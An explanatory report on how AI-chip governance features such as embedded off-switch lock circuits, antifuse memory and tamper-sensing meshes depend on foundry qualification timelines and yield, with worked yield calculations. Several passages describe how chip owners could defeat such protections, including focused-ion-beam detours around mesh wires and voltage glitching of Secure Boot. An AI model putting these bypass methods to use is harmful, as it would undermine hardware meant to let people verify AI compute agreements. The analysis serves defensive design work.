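# Foundry qualification and yield risk for chip security features that need new manufacturing steps

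## How AI chips are made, and which governance features need new factory steps

A governance feature is a function in a chip that lets outsiders verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. Researchers have proposed such features for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, so that states or companies could prove to one another that they are keeping an agreement about AI. Many need only ordinary circuits or new firmware. Some add physical protection, such as a mesh of fine wires that detects drilling, a memory that erases itself, a reactive coating, or a sealed package.

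Physical protection raises a manufacturing problem because a chip factory can make only structures for which it has worked out the steps, shown that the result lasts, and reduced losses to an acceptable level. Qualification is the use of stress tests and statistics to show that a process or product lasts long enough. Yield is the share of manufactured chips or packages that work. When a feature needs a new step, qualification and yield are both uncertain until the factory has done this work again, which can take years.

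### From a design to a packaged accelerator

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI accelerator, and a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, manufactures it. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry. Samsung and Intel compete with it, and SMIC is the largest in China. Each generation of a foundry's manufacturing process is called a node and has a name such as TSMC N2 or Intel 18A. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Those customers share a limited set of processes, so a foundry has good reason not to change a process for one buyer's security feature.

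The designer's engineers describe the chip's logic in code. Software turns the code into a layout, a stack of flat drawings that show where every transistor and wire goes. The designer then hands the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, plates that each carry one pattern. A mask layer is one patterned layer of the chip, printed with its own mask or set of masks.

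Production starts with a wafer, a bare disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. To make a layer, the foundry typically coats the wafer with a film and then a light-sensitive resist, projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, develops it, etches the film through the gaps, and cleans and measures the result. Each new layer must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. A leading-edge chip takes dozens of these rounds, and one stray particle in any of them can ruin it. The finest layers are printed with extreme-ultraviolet light, and a wafer spends months in the factory.

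The transistors come first, in and just above the silicon. Over them the foundry builds the wiring: a dozen or more layers of metal lines, separated by insulator and joined by vertical plugs, very fine at the bottom and thick at the top. This order limits what anyone can add later. Some of the transistor steps run at temperatures that would wreck finished wiring, so a feature in the upper layers has to make do with gentler processing, at roughly 400 °C or below. (The newest processes also run power wires across the back of the wafer, a surface that some protection schemes would like to have for themselves.)

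After finishing the last layer, the foundry tests each die (a bare chip) with electrical probes, cuts up the wafer and sends the good dies to packaging. Accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins several chips and memory stacks into one unit with very fine connections. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, processor dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a thin slab with dense wiring. The interposer goes onto a larger substrate, and the finished package goes onto a circuit board with its power supply and cooling.

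### The process design kit and the road to volume

Chip designers need to know what a node can print and how its transistors behave. The foundry supplies this information in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files with design rules, device models and automatic checks. The rules set limits such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum spacing between wires. Design software uses the models to predict how fast a circuit will run before it is made. A foundry's customers can't use a structure that is missing from the kit, so if the kit has no layer for a sensor mesh, designers can't include one.

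Foundries release the kit in numbered versions, and the version number is the closest thing outsiders have to a public measure of a node's maturity. Ali Farhang, who oversees Intel's kits, calls the release cycle "the clock that orchestrates technology development" in *What Is the Intel 14A PDK 0.9, and Why Does It Matter*, a November 2026 interview in Design & Reuse. Each release puts the foundry's researchers, design software makers, suppliers of reusable circuit blocks and customers on the same schedule.

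The version numbers of process design kits follow industry custom rather than a strict standard, but the stages are fairly regular. The earliest kits contain mostly predictions, which help customers judge whether a node is worth their interest. Around version 0.5, the rules are firm enough for engineers to lay out reusable blocks and test chips, though details will still change. Test chips carry memory arrays and rows of sample transistors instead of a product, and measurements from them replace the predictions. *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) explains that "silicon-backed validation" means Intel has checked the rules and models of version 0.9 against real test chips. Ben Sell, who leads Intel's 14A work, says many customers wait for version 0.9 before they start a product design, because a design begun then can enter the factory around the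 time the foundry certifies the process. By version 1.0, the foundry is saying it is confident that the node can go into high-volume production.

The next stage is risk production, in which the foundry makes early wafers of real products before full qualification, and the customer bears part of the risk that the wafers fail or the process changes. Volume production starts after qualification finishes, and the process keeps changing as engineers find and fix sources of defects. The stages overlap and the order varies. TSMC completed reliability qualification of its N16HV display-driver process and verified the yield of customers' test chips in 2025, and left validation of production yield to 2026.

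Intel's 14A node is partway through this process. Version 0.5 of its process design kit (PDK) was complete by 23 July 2026, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). Version 0.9 became available in the last week of October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*, and version 1.0 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Intel plans risk production for its own products in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. In December, an executive said Intel would report progress once engineers had data from finished wafers, according to a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026). TSMC's rival node, A14, is at a similar point. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported version 0.9 of its PDK on 26 November.

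Those 14A dates after October 2026 are plans. TSMC's annual report for 2025 has two useful cases of intervals that a foundry has completed.

The first is N3X, a variant of TSMC's 3-nanometre process tuned for high-performance computing. TSMC introduced it in 2023, completed qualification in 2024 and began volume production in 2025. The report gives only years, so the time from introduction to volume production could be anywhere from just over one year to almost three.

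The second, N3A, is the automotive version of N3E, a process that was entering its third year of volume production in 2025. TSMC offered carmakers' chip designers an early kit in 2023, then released version 1.0 and completed automotive qualification in 2025. Proving a process already in production to a stricter standard still took about two years, which suggests that a foundry probably couldn't add a security layer to an existing node between one product and the next. Both variants started from a working 3-nanometre family, and work on each presumably began before TSMC announced it, so about two years looks more like a lower bound than an average for a feature that needs a new structure.

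The kit schedule also suggests when a foundry could add a new feature. By version 0.9 customers have begun to commit designs, and a new layer would change the electrical behaviour of the layers next to it, which would change the models those customers rely on. A foundry would more naturally add the layer in a later variant of the node. Variants usually keep the old design rules so that customers can reuse their blocks. Intel (2026) stressed this compatibility when it announced in June that 18A-P, a variant of 18A, was in risk production, and TSMC makes the same point about its N3C. A security layer that broke compatibility would make a variant much less attractive.

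### Why some authors want physical protection

Most chip security protects a user from thieves and spies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, points out that with a governance feature, the user may be the attacker. An owner who wants to break an agreement has the chip and can take as long as needed. The owner might alter the circuit that enforces a limit, or copy the secret key with which the chip signs its reports and use it to sign false ones. The tools for this are also getting cheaper, including scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's structure, and focused ion beams, which can cut or add material on a finished die.

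The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator, or a small group of them, in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that checks what the accelerator is doing. The enclosure is meant to withstand attacks by even highly motivated states, because it would back promises made by states.

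How strong the protection must be depends on whether the promise concerns past or future use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion paper, argues that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past use, because an inspector who finds a broken enclosure knows that something is wrong. For a promise about future use, the enclosure must detect the attack and permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

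Other researchers think circuits can suffice. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need no new hardware, only firmware that builds on existing functions such as Secure Boot, which lets a chip run only code signed by its manufacturer. Some designers of chip locks think that many copies of an ordinary lock circuit, spread over the die, would be so hard to remove one by one that no enclosure is necessary. Petrie and Aarne themselves accept that protected software may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat it, but they doubt it would withstand a sophisticated state with unrestricted access to the chips. One known attack on Secure Boot, for instance, briefly disturbs the voltage as the chip checks the signature, so that an undefended device accepts unsigned code.

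So the disagreement is largely about who the attacker is and whether anyone will inspect the hardware. Timing also matters, because the world's stock of unprotected accelerators grows every month. For that reason, O'Gara and colleagues consider approaches that need significant changes to chip design less promising. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that adding changes to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Their guess does not distinguish between changes that use existing factory steps and changes that need new ones.

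### The protections on offer

Petrie and Aarne list several ways to detect an intrusion. One is to run a serpentine conductor through the wall of the enclosure and measure its capacitance. Another is to measure the resistance of a conductive mesh. A drill or probe that disturbs the conductor changes the reading. A third is to send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and measure changes in how they propagate, though tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite have so far used only metallic probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. All of these methods need power, which a battery must supply when the machine is off or in transit.

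A physically unclonable function (PUF) can work without the battery. It turns small manufacturing variations, such as the exact electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, into a secret key. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, which destroys the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensing reacts in closer to milliseconds. When the chip uses the key, it also has to pass through wires and registers, where an attacker may be able to read it.

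For the response, the mildest option is to erase keys and data. To disable the accelerator for good, Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Large capacitors, charged in normal operation, discharge into sensitive parts of the chip and burn them out. The main die needs no change.
- Antifuses, tiny one-time switches that start open and close permanently under high voltage, sit in the chip by the thousand or million. The chip works only with a particular pattern of them, which the tamper response scrambles.
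- Nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, ignites from a small electrical pulse and destroys the circuits beneath it with heat.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest releasing acid onto the silicon, or shattering the chip with a material that expands when heated. They propose mounting components in ways that show if someone has taken them apart.

These proposals fall into four classes based on what the chip factory has to do, plus a group that needs nothing from the factory. Some features belong to different classes depending on how a designer builds them.

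| Feature | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor on the main die; encryption engine; voltage and temperature sensors | Circuits only | Standard transistors and wiring are enough |
| Fuses and antifuses | Circuits only, if the kit already offers the cell | Otherwise the foundry must develop one |
| Sensing mesh over the die | Extra mask layer | Circuits only, if the mesh fits into existing wiring layers |
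| Self-wiping key memory | Circuits only with a battery; otherwise usually extra mask layers | Memory that holds data without power often needs a special material too |
| Nanothermite, acid, expanding filler, hard-to-remove coating | Special material | The normal process has no such substance in it |
| Guarantee processor as a chiplet (a small separate chip in the same package); enclosure around a single package | Packaging step | Assembly changes and the main die largely stays as it is |
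| Board-level capacitors; sealed trays or racks; seals and cameras | None | Others can add them after the package is finished |

The last row covers much of the FlexHEG design. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator as closely, but they expose more surface to attack, and one breach gives access to many chips.

### What each class asks of the foundry

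A designer can build a circuits-only feature from cells and models already in the kit. The foundry's existing qualification of the process still applies, and only the finished product needs its usual tests. The feature does add area, though, and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. Going by Petrie and Aarne's numbers, the addition could be small. A guarantee processor able to double-check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Encryption would need more. By their order-of-magnitude estimate, encrypting everything that passes over the fast links between Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 3% of a chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%, though dedicated hardware might lower these figures.

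If a feature needs an extra mask layer, the foundry has to revise its design kit. It must define the layer, write rules for it, measure its resistance and capacitance, extend the automatic checks and release the updated kit to customers. It must also qualify both the new layer and its neighbours, because the added steps expose structures it had already approved to more heat and chemicals. Each wafer also goes through at least one more round of coating, printing, etching and cleaning, which can introduce new defects in any of its chips.

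A small loss of yield would not necessarily rule out such a feature. Suppose 60 of every 100 dies work and the new layer spoils one of the 60. The cost per good die then rises by 1.7%, not counting the extra processing. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires the feature and 20% with high-level political backing. These percentages apply to the cost of a whole data centre. Bare dies are a modest part of that cost, so losing a percentage point or two of die yield would raise the total by less than even the lowest threshold. Delaying a new accelerator by a year would hurt its maker far more than this loss of yield.

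Special materials are harder to bound in this way. Foundries keep unfamiliar substances away from their main production tools because traces of the wrong metal can ruin transistors on other customers' wafers. A new material may therefore need its own equipment or a separate building, or the foundry may insist that someone else apply it after the wafer leaves. The kit needs a model of the material if it forms part of a device, and at least keep-out rules if it only sits on top. Qualification has to show that the material neither degrades nor damages its surroundings over years of heat. Nanothermite must also survive soldering and a working life on a hot accelerator without igniting, and still ignite reliably when needed. Existing anti-tamper work gives limited guidance. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the hardware-security literature concerns low-power devices such as smart cards,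 while AI chips draw hundreds of watts.

Adding a security feature during packaging leaves the transistor process and its design kit unchanged. The foundry or packaging company has separate rules for assembly, such as limits on the size and spacing of connections, and a security chiplet or enclosure must either fit within these rules or have them extended. The whole package must then be qualified, which includes surviving repeated heating and cooling without cracks or lifted joints. Cooling may be the tightest constraint. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so any barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well. A failed assembly step can also destroy processor dies and memory stacks that already passed their own tests, so each percentage point of yield is worth much more in packaging than on the wafer.

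Tamper-responsive features in any of the classes can also cause losses after the sale. A false alarm that wipes a key or burns out a chip removes a working accelerator from service, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low false-alarm rate per chip would disrupt training in a cluster of thousands. The foundry's usual qualification tests whether a chip keeps working, so somebody must also test whether these features disable the chip only when they should.

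## Lock circuits and antifuse memory: features built from existing steps

An off-switch for AI chips is a good test of how much a designer can build with existing manufacturing steps. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes distributing thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator die. Each block performs a simple operation essential to the chip, such as routing data packets left or right, and stops if it has not recently received permission.

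Every block keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers up and falls by one with each operation. To refill it, the block generates a nonce, a single-use random number. The chip's owner passes the nonce to whoever authorises use, perhaps a regulator, who signs it with a private key and sends it back as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuit and, if the signature is valid, raises the allowance. Old licences don't work because each is valid for only one nonce. Scanning the block doesn't help an attacker either, since the key inside it is public. Petrie chose a lock that needs continual permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown, shielded location.

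Repeating the blocks across a chip protects it because an attacker would have to defeat most of them, one at a time, without damaging the working logic packed around them.

### Checking the area

Petrie starts from a published circuit that does the signature mathematics in just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

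The sum is right, but Petrie presents a share of transistors as a share of the die's area. Much of an accelerator is memory, which packs transistors more tightly than logic does. The rounding also leaves only about 1,000 gates for everything else in the block, and storing a 128-bit nonce would probably use more than half of them. So 0.5% is probably too low, though even four times that would be only 2% of the die.

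The effect on yield would be small too. On a die of about 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of an H100, blocks covering 0.5% of the area would take up 0.04 square centimetres. If the defect density averaged 0.1 chip-killing defects per square centimetre, defects in the blocks would ruin about 0.4% of dies. Accelerator makers often save a die with a local defect by switching off the faulty unit, and they could do the same here if they also switched off the logic that the bad block controls. They could not safely include a way to bypass a bad block, because attackers would look for it.

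The communication estimate needs a larger correction. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, but 10,000 128-bit nonces total 160 kilobytes. Petrie already worries that operators of isolated data centres will suspect that such traffic leaks their secrets.

### How antifuse memory works

Petrie's main block stores nothing permanently. But ten thousand identical blocks would all share any design flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing in other kinds of block, several of which need antifuses.

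An antifuse, the one-time switch that some tamper responses would use, stores a bit when electrical stress lowers its resistance (Choe, 2018). In an ordinary electrical fuse, a strong current through a thin link raises the resistance instead. *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* (Balachandran, 2025) describes an antifuse memory that Synopsys, a design-software company, sells as a ready-made block with cells built from transistors. To store a 1, a high voltage breaks down the thin oxide under a transistor's gate, leaving a conducting filament through it. Current can then leak from the gate into the body of the transistor, and the chip reads that leakage as a 1. A cell with intact oxide reads as 0.

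Antifuses normally need no added mask because the foundry already makes a thin oxide for every transistor on the die. Synopsys advertises this advantage for one of its designs, and eMemory (2024), a Taiwanese company, reported that its rival antifuse memory, NeoFuse, needed no extra masks on TSMC's N4P process.

Petrie's variants need very different numbers of antifuse bits. A block that replaces the random nonce with a counter needs about 2,000 bits to cover daily licences for five years. One that uses a shared secret key needs 256. The third kind uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reproduce 50 of them. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip were of this kind, the chip would need 100 million antifuse bits. The largest NeoFuse array on TSMC's N3P process has 4K × 40 bits, or about 164,000, according to Electronics World's *eMemory's NeoFuse one-time programmable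 memory suitable for Advanced AI and HPC devices*. The chip would need around 600 such arrays, so designers could realistically use this variant for only a small fraction of the blocks.

For the shared-key variant, Petrie gives an area of 20 square micrometres for an encryption circuit on a 40-nanometre process. That area would fit perhaps a few dozen gates, but such a circuit needs thousands. The intended figure was probably nearer 20,000 square micrometres. If logic has shrunk about twentyfold since the 40-nanometre process, 10,000 copies would cover about 10 square millimetres, a little over 1% of an H100-sized die. That is still acceptable, but Petrie's claim of "tens of thousands" of copies in under 1% looks too optimistic.

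### What "no new step" still requires

Chip designers buy many parts of a chip as finished blocks from other companies. Some are soft blocks, code that design software turns into circuits made of standard logic cells the foundry has already qualified. Others are hard blocks, fixed layouts that fit only one process. Petrie's main security block is almost entirely soft, so a designer could include it as soon as a node's design kit is ready, though someone would still have to measure how random its random-number generator is on real silicon. Synopsys supplies a soft controller for antifuse memory, but the memory array and its power supply come as a single hard block.

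The supplier has to redesign that hard block for each node, because the foundry will not adjust its process to suit one component. An eMemory engineer quoted in EDACafe's *Powering the NVM and Embedded Chip Security Technologies* calls such tailoring impractical, and says that at 5 nanometres the memory had to handle a drop in rated supply voltage from 1.8 to 1.2 volts. Breaking the oxide still takes a high voltage, which has to be generated on the chip by a circuit called a charge pump. Lee (2024), in *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications*, explains that thinner insulators make this harder. The pump's transistors have to be larger to withstand the voltage, which makes the whole block larger.

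Cell size also matters. Balachandran writes that the oxide may not break properly if the cell is too small. If the cell is too large, the oxide may break in several places or only partly, and a partial break can fade over time until a written bit reads as unwritten.

The supplier then makes a test chip, which can share a wafer with other companies' designs to save money. Intel offers such shared runs on its leading processes (*Advancing microelectronics for aerospace, defense, and government*, 2026). When the chips come back, engineers look for cells that leak before anyone has written to them, cells that fail to program, and neighbouring cells that change by accident. To test lifetime, they run the memory hot and under power for long periods and check that the cell currents stay steady. Synopsys reports no drift in these tests and guarantees that stored data will last at least ten years.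 It also builds in spare bits and error correction, since a few cells will fail anyway. Lee presents eMemory's success on N4P at the first attempt as an achievement, which suggests that suppliers sometimes need a second test chip.

Once the block is qualified, the foundry can add it to the catalogue of third-party designs it offers customers. Designers may use a block before then, but they take on the risk that it fails in their product.

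### Qualification dates by foundry

eMemory has announced enough dates at TSMC to show how long this takes. eMemory (2023) reported qualification on N5, and later announcements covered N5A, the automotive version of N5 (eMemory (2024) gave the result in July), and N3P, which eMemory (2025) called its first memory of this type on that process. The September 2026 status comes from Design & Reuse's *eMemory Recognized with TSMC Open Innovation Platform® (OIP) Partner of the Year*.

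| TSMC process | Test chip tape-out | Qualification announced | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | No date given | 18 April 2023 | – |
| N4P | No date given | 25 January 2024 | – |
| N5A | Planned for second quarter of 2023 | 3 July 2024 | 12–15 months |
| N3P | Planned for first quarter of 2024 | 26 June 2025 | 15–18 months |
| N3C and N2P | Complete by 29 September 2026 | None by that date | – |
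| N2 | In development on 29 September 2026 | None by that date | – |

The intervals assume that the test chips went out on schedule. The N5A result itself came about a quarter later than eMemory had planned.

The wait is longer when measured from the start of volume production. N5 was already bringing TSMC revenue in 2020, according to a forum post by DisEnchantment in *Leading Edge Foundry Node advances*, so eMemory's block arrived roughly three years later. The forum post is a weak source for that date. The 2023 announcement was also for a version with a built-in identity circuit, so a plainer memory may have been ready sooner.

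N2 is a better-documented comparison. TSMC planned to begin mass production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025 and of N2P, its improved version, in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Confirms N2P for 2H26* (2025). If the N2P test chip takes as long as the earlier ones, eMemory should qualify its memory on N2P in late 2027 or early 2028. That would be about two years after N2 entered production and perhaps 12 to 18 months after N2P did.

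Customers are not waiting for it. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that by July 2026 they had taped out four times as many designs on N2 as on TSMC's 3-nanometre technology at the same stage. Those designers presumably use other suppliers' memories, unqualified versions, or the foundry's own electrical fuses. Synopsys, whose products compete with those fuses, calls them easy to hack.

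eMemory is not unusually slow, as far as public records show. Synopsys lists its antifuse memory as verified in silicon on TSMC's N7, N6, N5, N5A and N4P, with nothing newer. Attopsemi (2026), which sells another one-time memory without added masks, announced in February 2026 that its design had worked on a 7-nanometre process.

Intel has taken longer. eMemory joined Intel's alliance of block suppliers in February 2022 to develop one-time memory for Intel's leading processes (eMemory, 2022). Production on Intel 18A began in Arizona in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Fab Tracker October 2025* (2025). In May 2026 eMemory was still working with Intel to bring its identity circuits to 18A (Design & Reuse, *eMemory Technology Inc (ROCO:3529) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). The 2022 announcement did not name 18A, so work on that node may have started well after the partnership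 did.

Drawing the layout is probably not the main delay. QuickLogic produced a hard block of reprogrammable logic for 18A in six months, although that block does not have to withstand an antifuse's voltages. Identity circuits can also avoid antifuses. Intrinsic ID derives a chip's identity from SRAM, the ordinary fast memory on the die. At power-up, SRAM cells settle into a random but repeatable pattern of ones and zeros. Intrinsic ID's product was running on the older Intel 16 process when the company joined Intel's alliance. Jmem Tek (2026) brought another set of identity circuits to the alliance in March.

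Samsung's qualification dates are harder to find. Kilopass (2010) licensed antifuse memory to Samsung's foundry for its advanced logic processes of the time, and Choe found antifuses in one of Samsung's 18-nanometre memory chips in 2018. There seems to be no public qualification date for antifuse memory on Samsung's 5-nanometre or newer logic nodes. Samsung clearly knows the technology, but an outsider can't tell which of its current nodes have a qualified block.

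Commercial demand should keep this work going even without an AI agreement. On an August 2026 earnings call, eMemory (2026) said that Microsoft, Google, Intel, AMD and Nvidia were backing Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks the first software the chip runs and proves the chip's identity. That part must store secrets and settings, and eMemory sells antifuses and identity circuits for this.

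### What standard circuits can protect

Standard circuits can do a lot to stop an attacker who works through software or has limited time with each chip. They can reject unsigned firmware, give every chip its own identity and prevent a stolen accelerator from running without fresh licences. Repeating the lock thousands of times also makes it harder to defeat by editing the die, since each chip would need thousands of precise cuts. Petrie notes that the features on advanced nodes are too fine for most common editing tools to resolve.

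Repeating the block adds much less protection against an attack that works on every block at once. A stolen signing key would unlock them all, and a logic error in the shared design or a route through the chip that bypasses the blocks might also defeat them. Petrie proposes splitting the signing key among several parties, mixing different designs and auditing the layout. These measures are sensible, but each depends on people doing work outside the block correctly.

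Stored secrets are less secure than the marketing sometimes implies. Synopsys warns that attackers with physical access can extract the contents of one-time memory even when the chip has no power, though it gives this warning while promoting a newer product that encrypts the contents. It also says written and unwritten antifuse cells are virtually impossible to tell apart visually. Petrie's main design avoids the extraction risk by storing no secret, but a chip that signs reports about its own use, as many verification schemes require, must hold or regenerate a private key.

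Ordinary circuits also don't protect the outside of the chip. They can't show an inspector that someone opened the package, and without a battery they can't react while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne accept that signals are much harder to alter when they stay within the main chip, but think a larger enclosure may still be needed to keep tools away from the chip's surface. Petrie also lists secure enclosures among the defences against physical tampering.

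Whether circuits suffice therefore depends on the attacker. Petrie designs mainly against a covert, non-state project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and treats a state working openly as a more ambitious case. The cost of attacking each chip separately could stop the covert project. A state could spend far more, and it might have helped to design or manufacture the chips.

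Petrie reports no layout, test chip or trial attack, so the cost of defeating thousands of blocks on a real die is still a guess. The foundry could use its existing steps to make a few hundred blocks on a shared test wafer for trial attacks.

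## A tamper-sensing mesh: what one added mask does to yield

A tamper-sensing mesh raises an alarm when someone digging through a chip's wiring disturbs the mesh's fine wires. Lock circuits built from standard cells can't detect digging in the wiring above them. Smartcard makers have long built tamper-sensing meshes into the upper wiring of their chips. An AI accelerator is far larger and uses far more power, so its mesh may need a wiring layer of its own.

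### How the mesh detects an attack

Most on-chip meshes are active shields. A circuit sends a changing pattern of bits along the mesh wires and compares what arrives with what it sent, so it can detect a cut wire from the wrong bits. An analogue shield instead measures a physical property, such as a wire's capacitance or the delay of a signal along it. It has to tolerate ordinary variation in that property, so an attacker can try to keep any change within the tolerance.

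*Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from theft, describes how attackers get past active shields. An attacker can use a focused ion beam to build a detour between two points on a mesh wire, then cut the original stretch between them and dig through the gap. The correct bits keep arriving through the detour. The attacker can also edit the detector so that it never raises the alarm.

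The detour is easy to plan if the mesh is simple. The security company IOActive (2010) compared two smartcard meshes under the microscope. ST's was a single wire zigzagging across the die, with grounded wires beside it. Infineon's had 20 separate circuits, four to a zone, with spacing that varied from one chip design to the next. By 2012 attackers had broken several shields whose geometry was easy to guess, according to *Random Active Shield*. The paper proposed routing the wires at random, so that an attacker has to work out which wire is which before building any detours.

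### Finding room in the upper wiring

According to *Defense-in-Depth*, an active shield usually takes up an entire routing layer, which is too much for cheap chips or processes with few layers. But Secure-IC sells a mesh whose wires can run between the power wires in the topmost layers, so the designer doesn't have to give up a layer. The patent *Integrated circuit chip protection against physical and/or electrical alterations* also describes detection wires inside a power grid that covers the top of the chip.

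The published overheads are small. Thales' *Active Shield* typically adds less than 3% to the silicon area, and on a 65-nanometre process it uses 5 microwatts to protect 2 square millimetres. At the same rate, covering an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take 2 milliwatts, which is negligible for a chip that uses hundreds of watts. But Thales lists working silicon only at 110, 90, 65 and 55 nanometres, all much older than the processes used to make accelerators.

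The mesh must also obey the foundry's design rules. *Random Active Shield* (Briais, 2012), a set of slides from Secure-IC, lists minimum spacings between wires and between vias (the vertical plugs that join layers), limits on how far wires may run in parallel, and limits on metal density. Antenna rules are particularly awkward for a mesh because it consists mostly of long wires. During manufacture, a long wire collects electric charge that can damage any transistor connected to it.

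An accelerator's power wires have little spare capacity. A chip that uses 1,200 watts at a little under one volt draws more than 1,200 amps, and the thick upper metal layers spread this current across the die. If a designer uses some of that metal for a mesh, the supply voltage sags more and the chip may have to run slower. Thick wires also make a poor mesh, because an ion beam can dig a hole much narrower than the gaps between them. The finer layers below would make a better mesh, but they are full of signal wires.

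A mesh over a small guarantee processor could probably fit into existing layers, with other wires routed around it. A mesh covering the whole die would be much easier to build in an added layer of fine wires. That layer would protect only the front of the die. Manufacturers mount accelerator dies face down, so the bare silicon back faces the cooler and needs different protection.

### Yield formulas and critical area

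The simplest yield model assumes that chip-killing defects land on the wafer independently and at random. If a die has area A and the defect density is D0, the average die receives A × D0 defects. The Poisson distribution then gives the share of dies that receive none:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a badly cleaned tool may put many of them in one place. Several defects in one die do no more harm than one, so for the same average, clustering leaves more dies untouched. The negative binomial model allows for this with a clustering parameter, α:

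Y = (1 + A × D0 / α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering. As α grows, the result approaches the Poisson one. Neither formula accounts for dies that work but can't be sold because they are too slow or use too much power.

Neither formula, as written, accounts for the die's layout. A speck of dust can bridge two wires only if it is wide enough to span the gap between them and lands in the right place. For a defect of a given size, the critical area is the part of the layout where the defect would cause a fault if its centre landed there. Engineers average this area over the range of defect sizes in their factory and use the result in place of A.

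A mesh with fine, closely spaced wires protects better than a coarser one because it leaves an attacker no gap to dig through. But it also has a larger critical area, and so a lower yield, because smaller specks can short or break the wires.

### The same layer on a large die and a small one

The illustrative figures below use the Poisson formula with a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre before the mesh. A mature mesh layer adds 0.005 to that density, and an immature one adds 0.05. The large die is about the size of an Nvidia H100, and the small one could be a security chiplet.

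| Die | Added layer | Yield before | Yield after | Share of good dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | Mature (0.005) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 3.9% |
| 8 cm² | Immature (0.05) | 44.9% | 30.1% | 33% |
| 1 cm² | Mature (0.005) | 90.5% | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 cm² | Immature (0.05) | 90.5% | 86.1% | 4.9% |

In this model, the share of otherwise good dies lost to the new layer depends only on the die's area and the layer's defects, not on the rest of the process. The small die loses only a slightly larger share to an immature layer than the large die loses to a mature one. This is a strong reason to try a new mesh on a chiplet first.

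Defect clustering changes the large-die results somewhat. With α set to 3, the yield before the mesh is added is 49%. If the mesh defects cluster in the same places as the other defects, the mature layer ruins 3.1% of otherwise good dies and the immature one ruins 26%. If they form their own clusters, the losses are 3.9% and 31%.

Foundries don't publish defect densities for single layers, so the two mesh figures have to be checked another way. If a density of 0.1 came equally from 80 mask layers, each would contribute 0.00125, and adding one more such layer would eliminate 1% of the good large dies. The mature figure of 0.005 is four times that contribution, which looks cautious but not unreasonable for a dense mesh over the whole die. A new wiring layer also usually needs a second mask, for the vias that connect it to the layer below. If the wiring and via layers each contributed 0.005,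 the loss would be 7.7%.

Conversely, removing steps may improve yield. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, suggests that TSMC's N5 process yielded slightly better than N7 at the same age partly because one extreme-ultraviolet step could replace four steps with older tools. N3E, the second version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, has fewer extreme-ultraviolet layers than the first. According to Shilov (2024), in *TSMC*, this made it cheaper and in some cases improved its yield. Both processes changed in many other ways, so neither case isolates the effect of one layer.

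The designer can also shrink the mesh. If it covers only a guarantee processor of 0.4 square centimetres, most defects in the new layer fall where there are no mesh wires to break. The immature layer then ruins about 2% of otherwise good dies instead of 33%. A small mesh suits Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of placing the guarantee processor close to tamper sensors and other fragile parts. Thousands of lock circuits spread across the die would need a mesh over the whole die to protect them from above.

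### Why switching off faulty parts may not help

Accelerator makers sell many dies that have defects. The H100's die has 144 computing units, and Nvidia enables 132 of them in the main version, so up to 12 can be faulty. If, again for illustration, such units fill 70% of an 8-square-centimetre die and there are always enough spares, only defects in the other 2.4 square centimetres ruin the chip. The share of dies fit for sale then rises from 45% to 79%.

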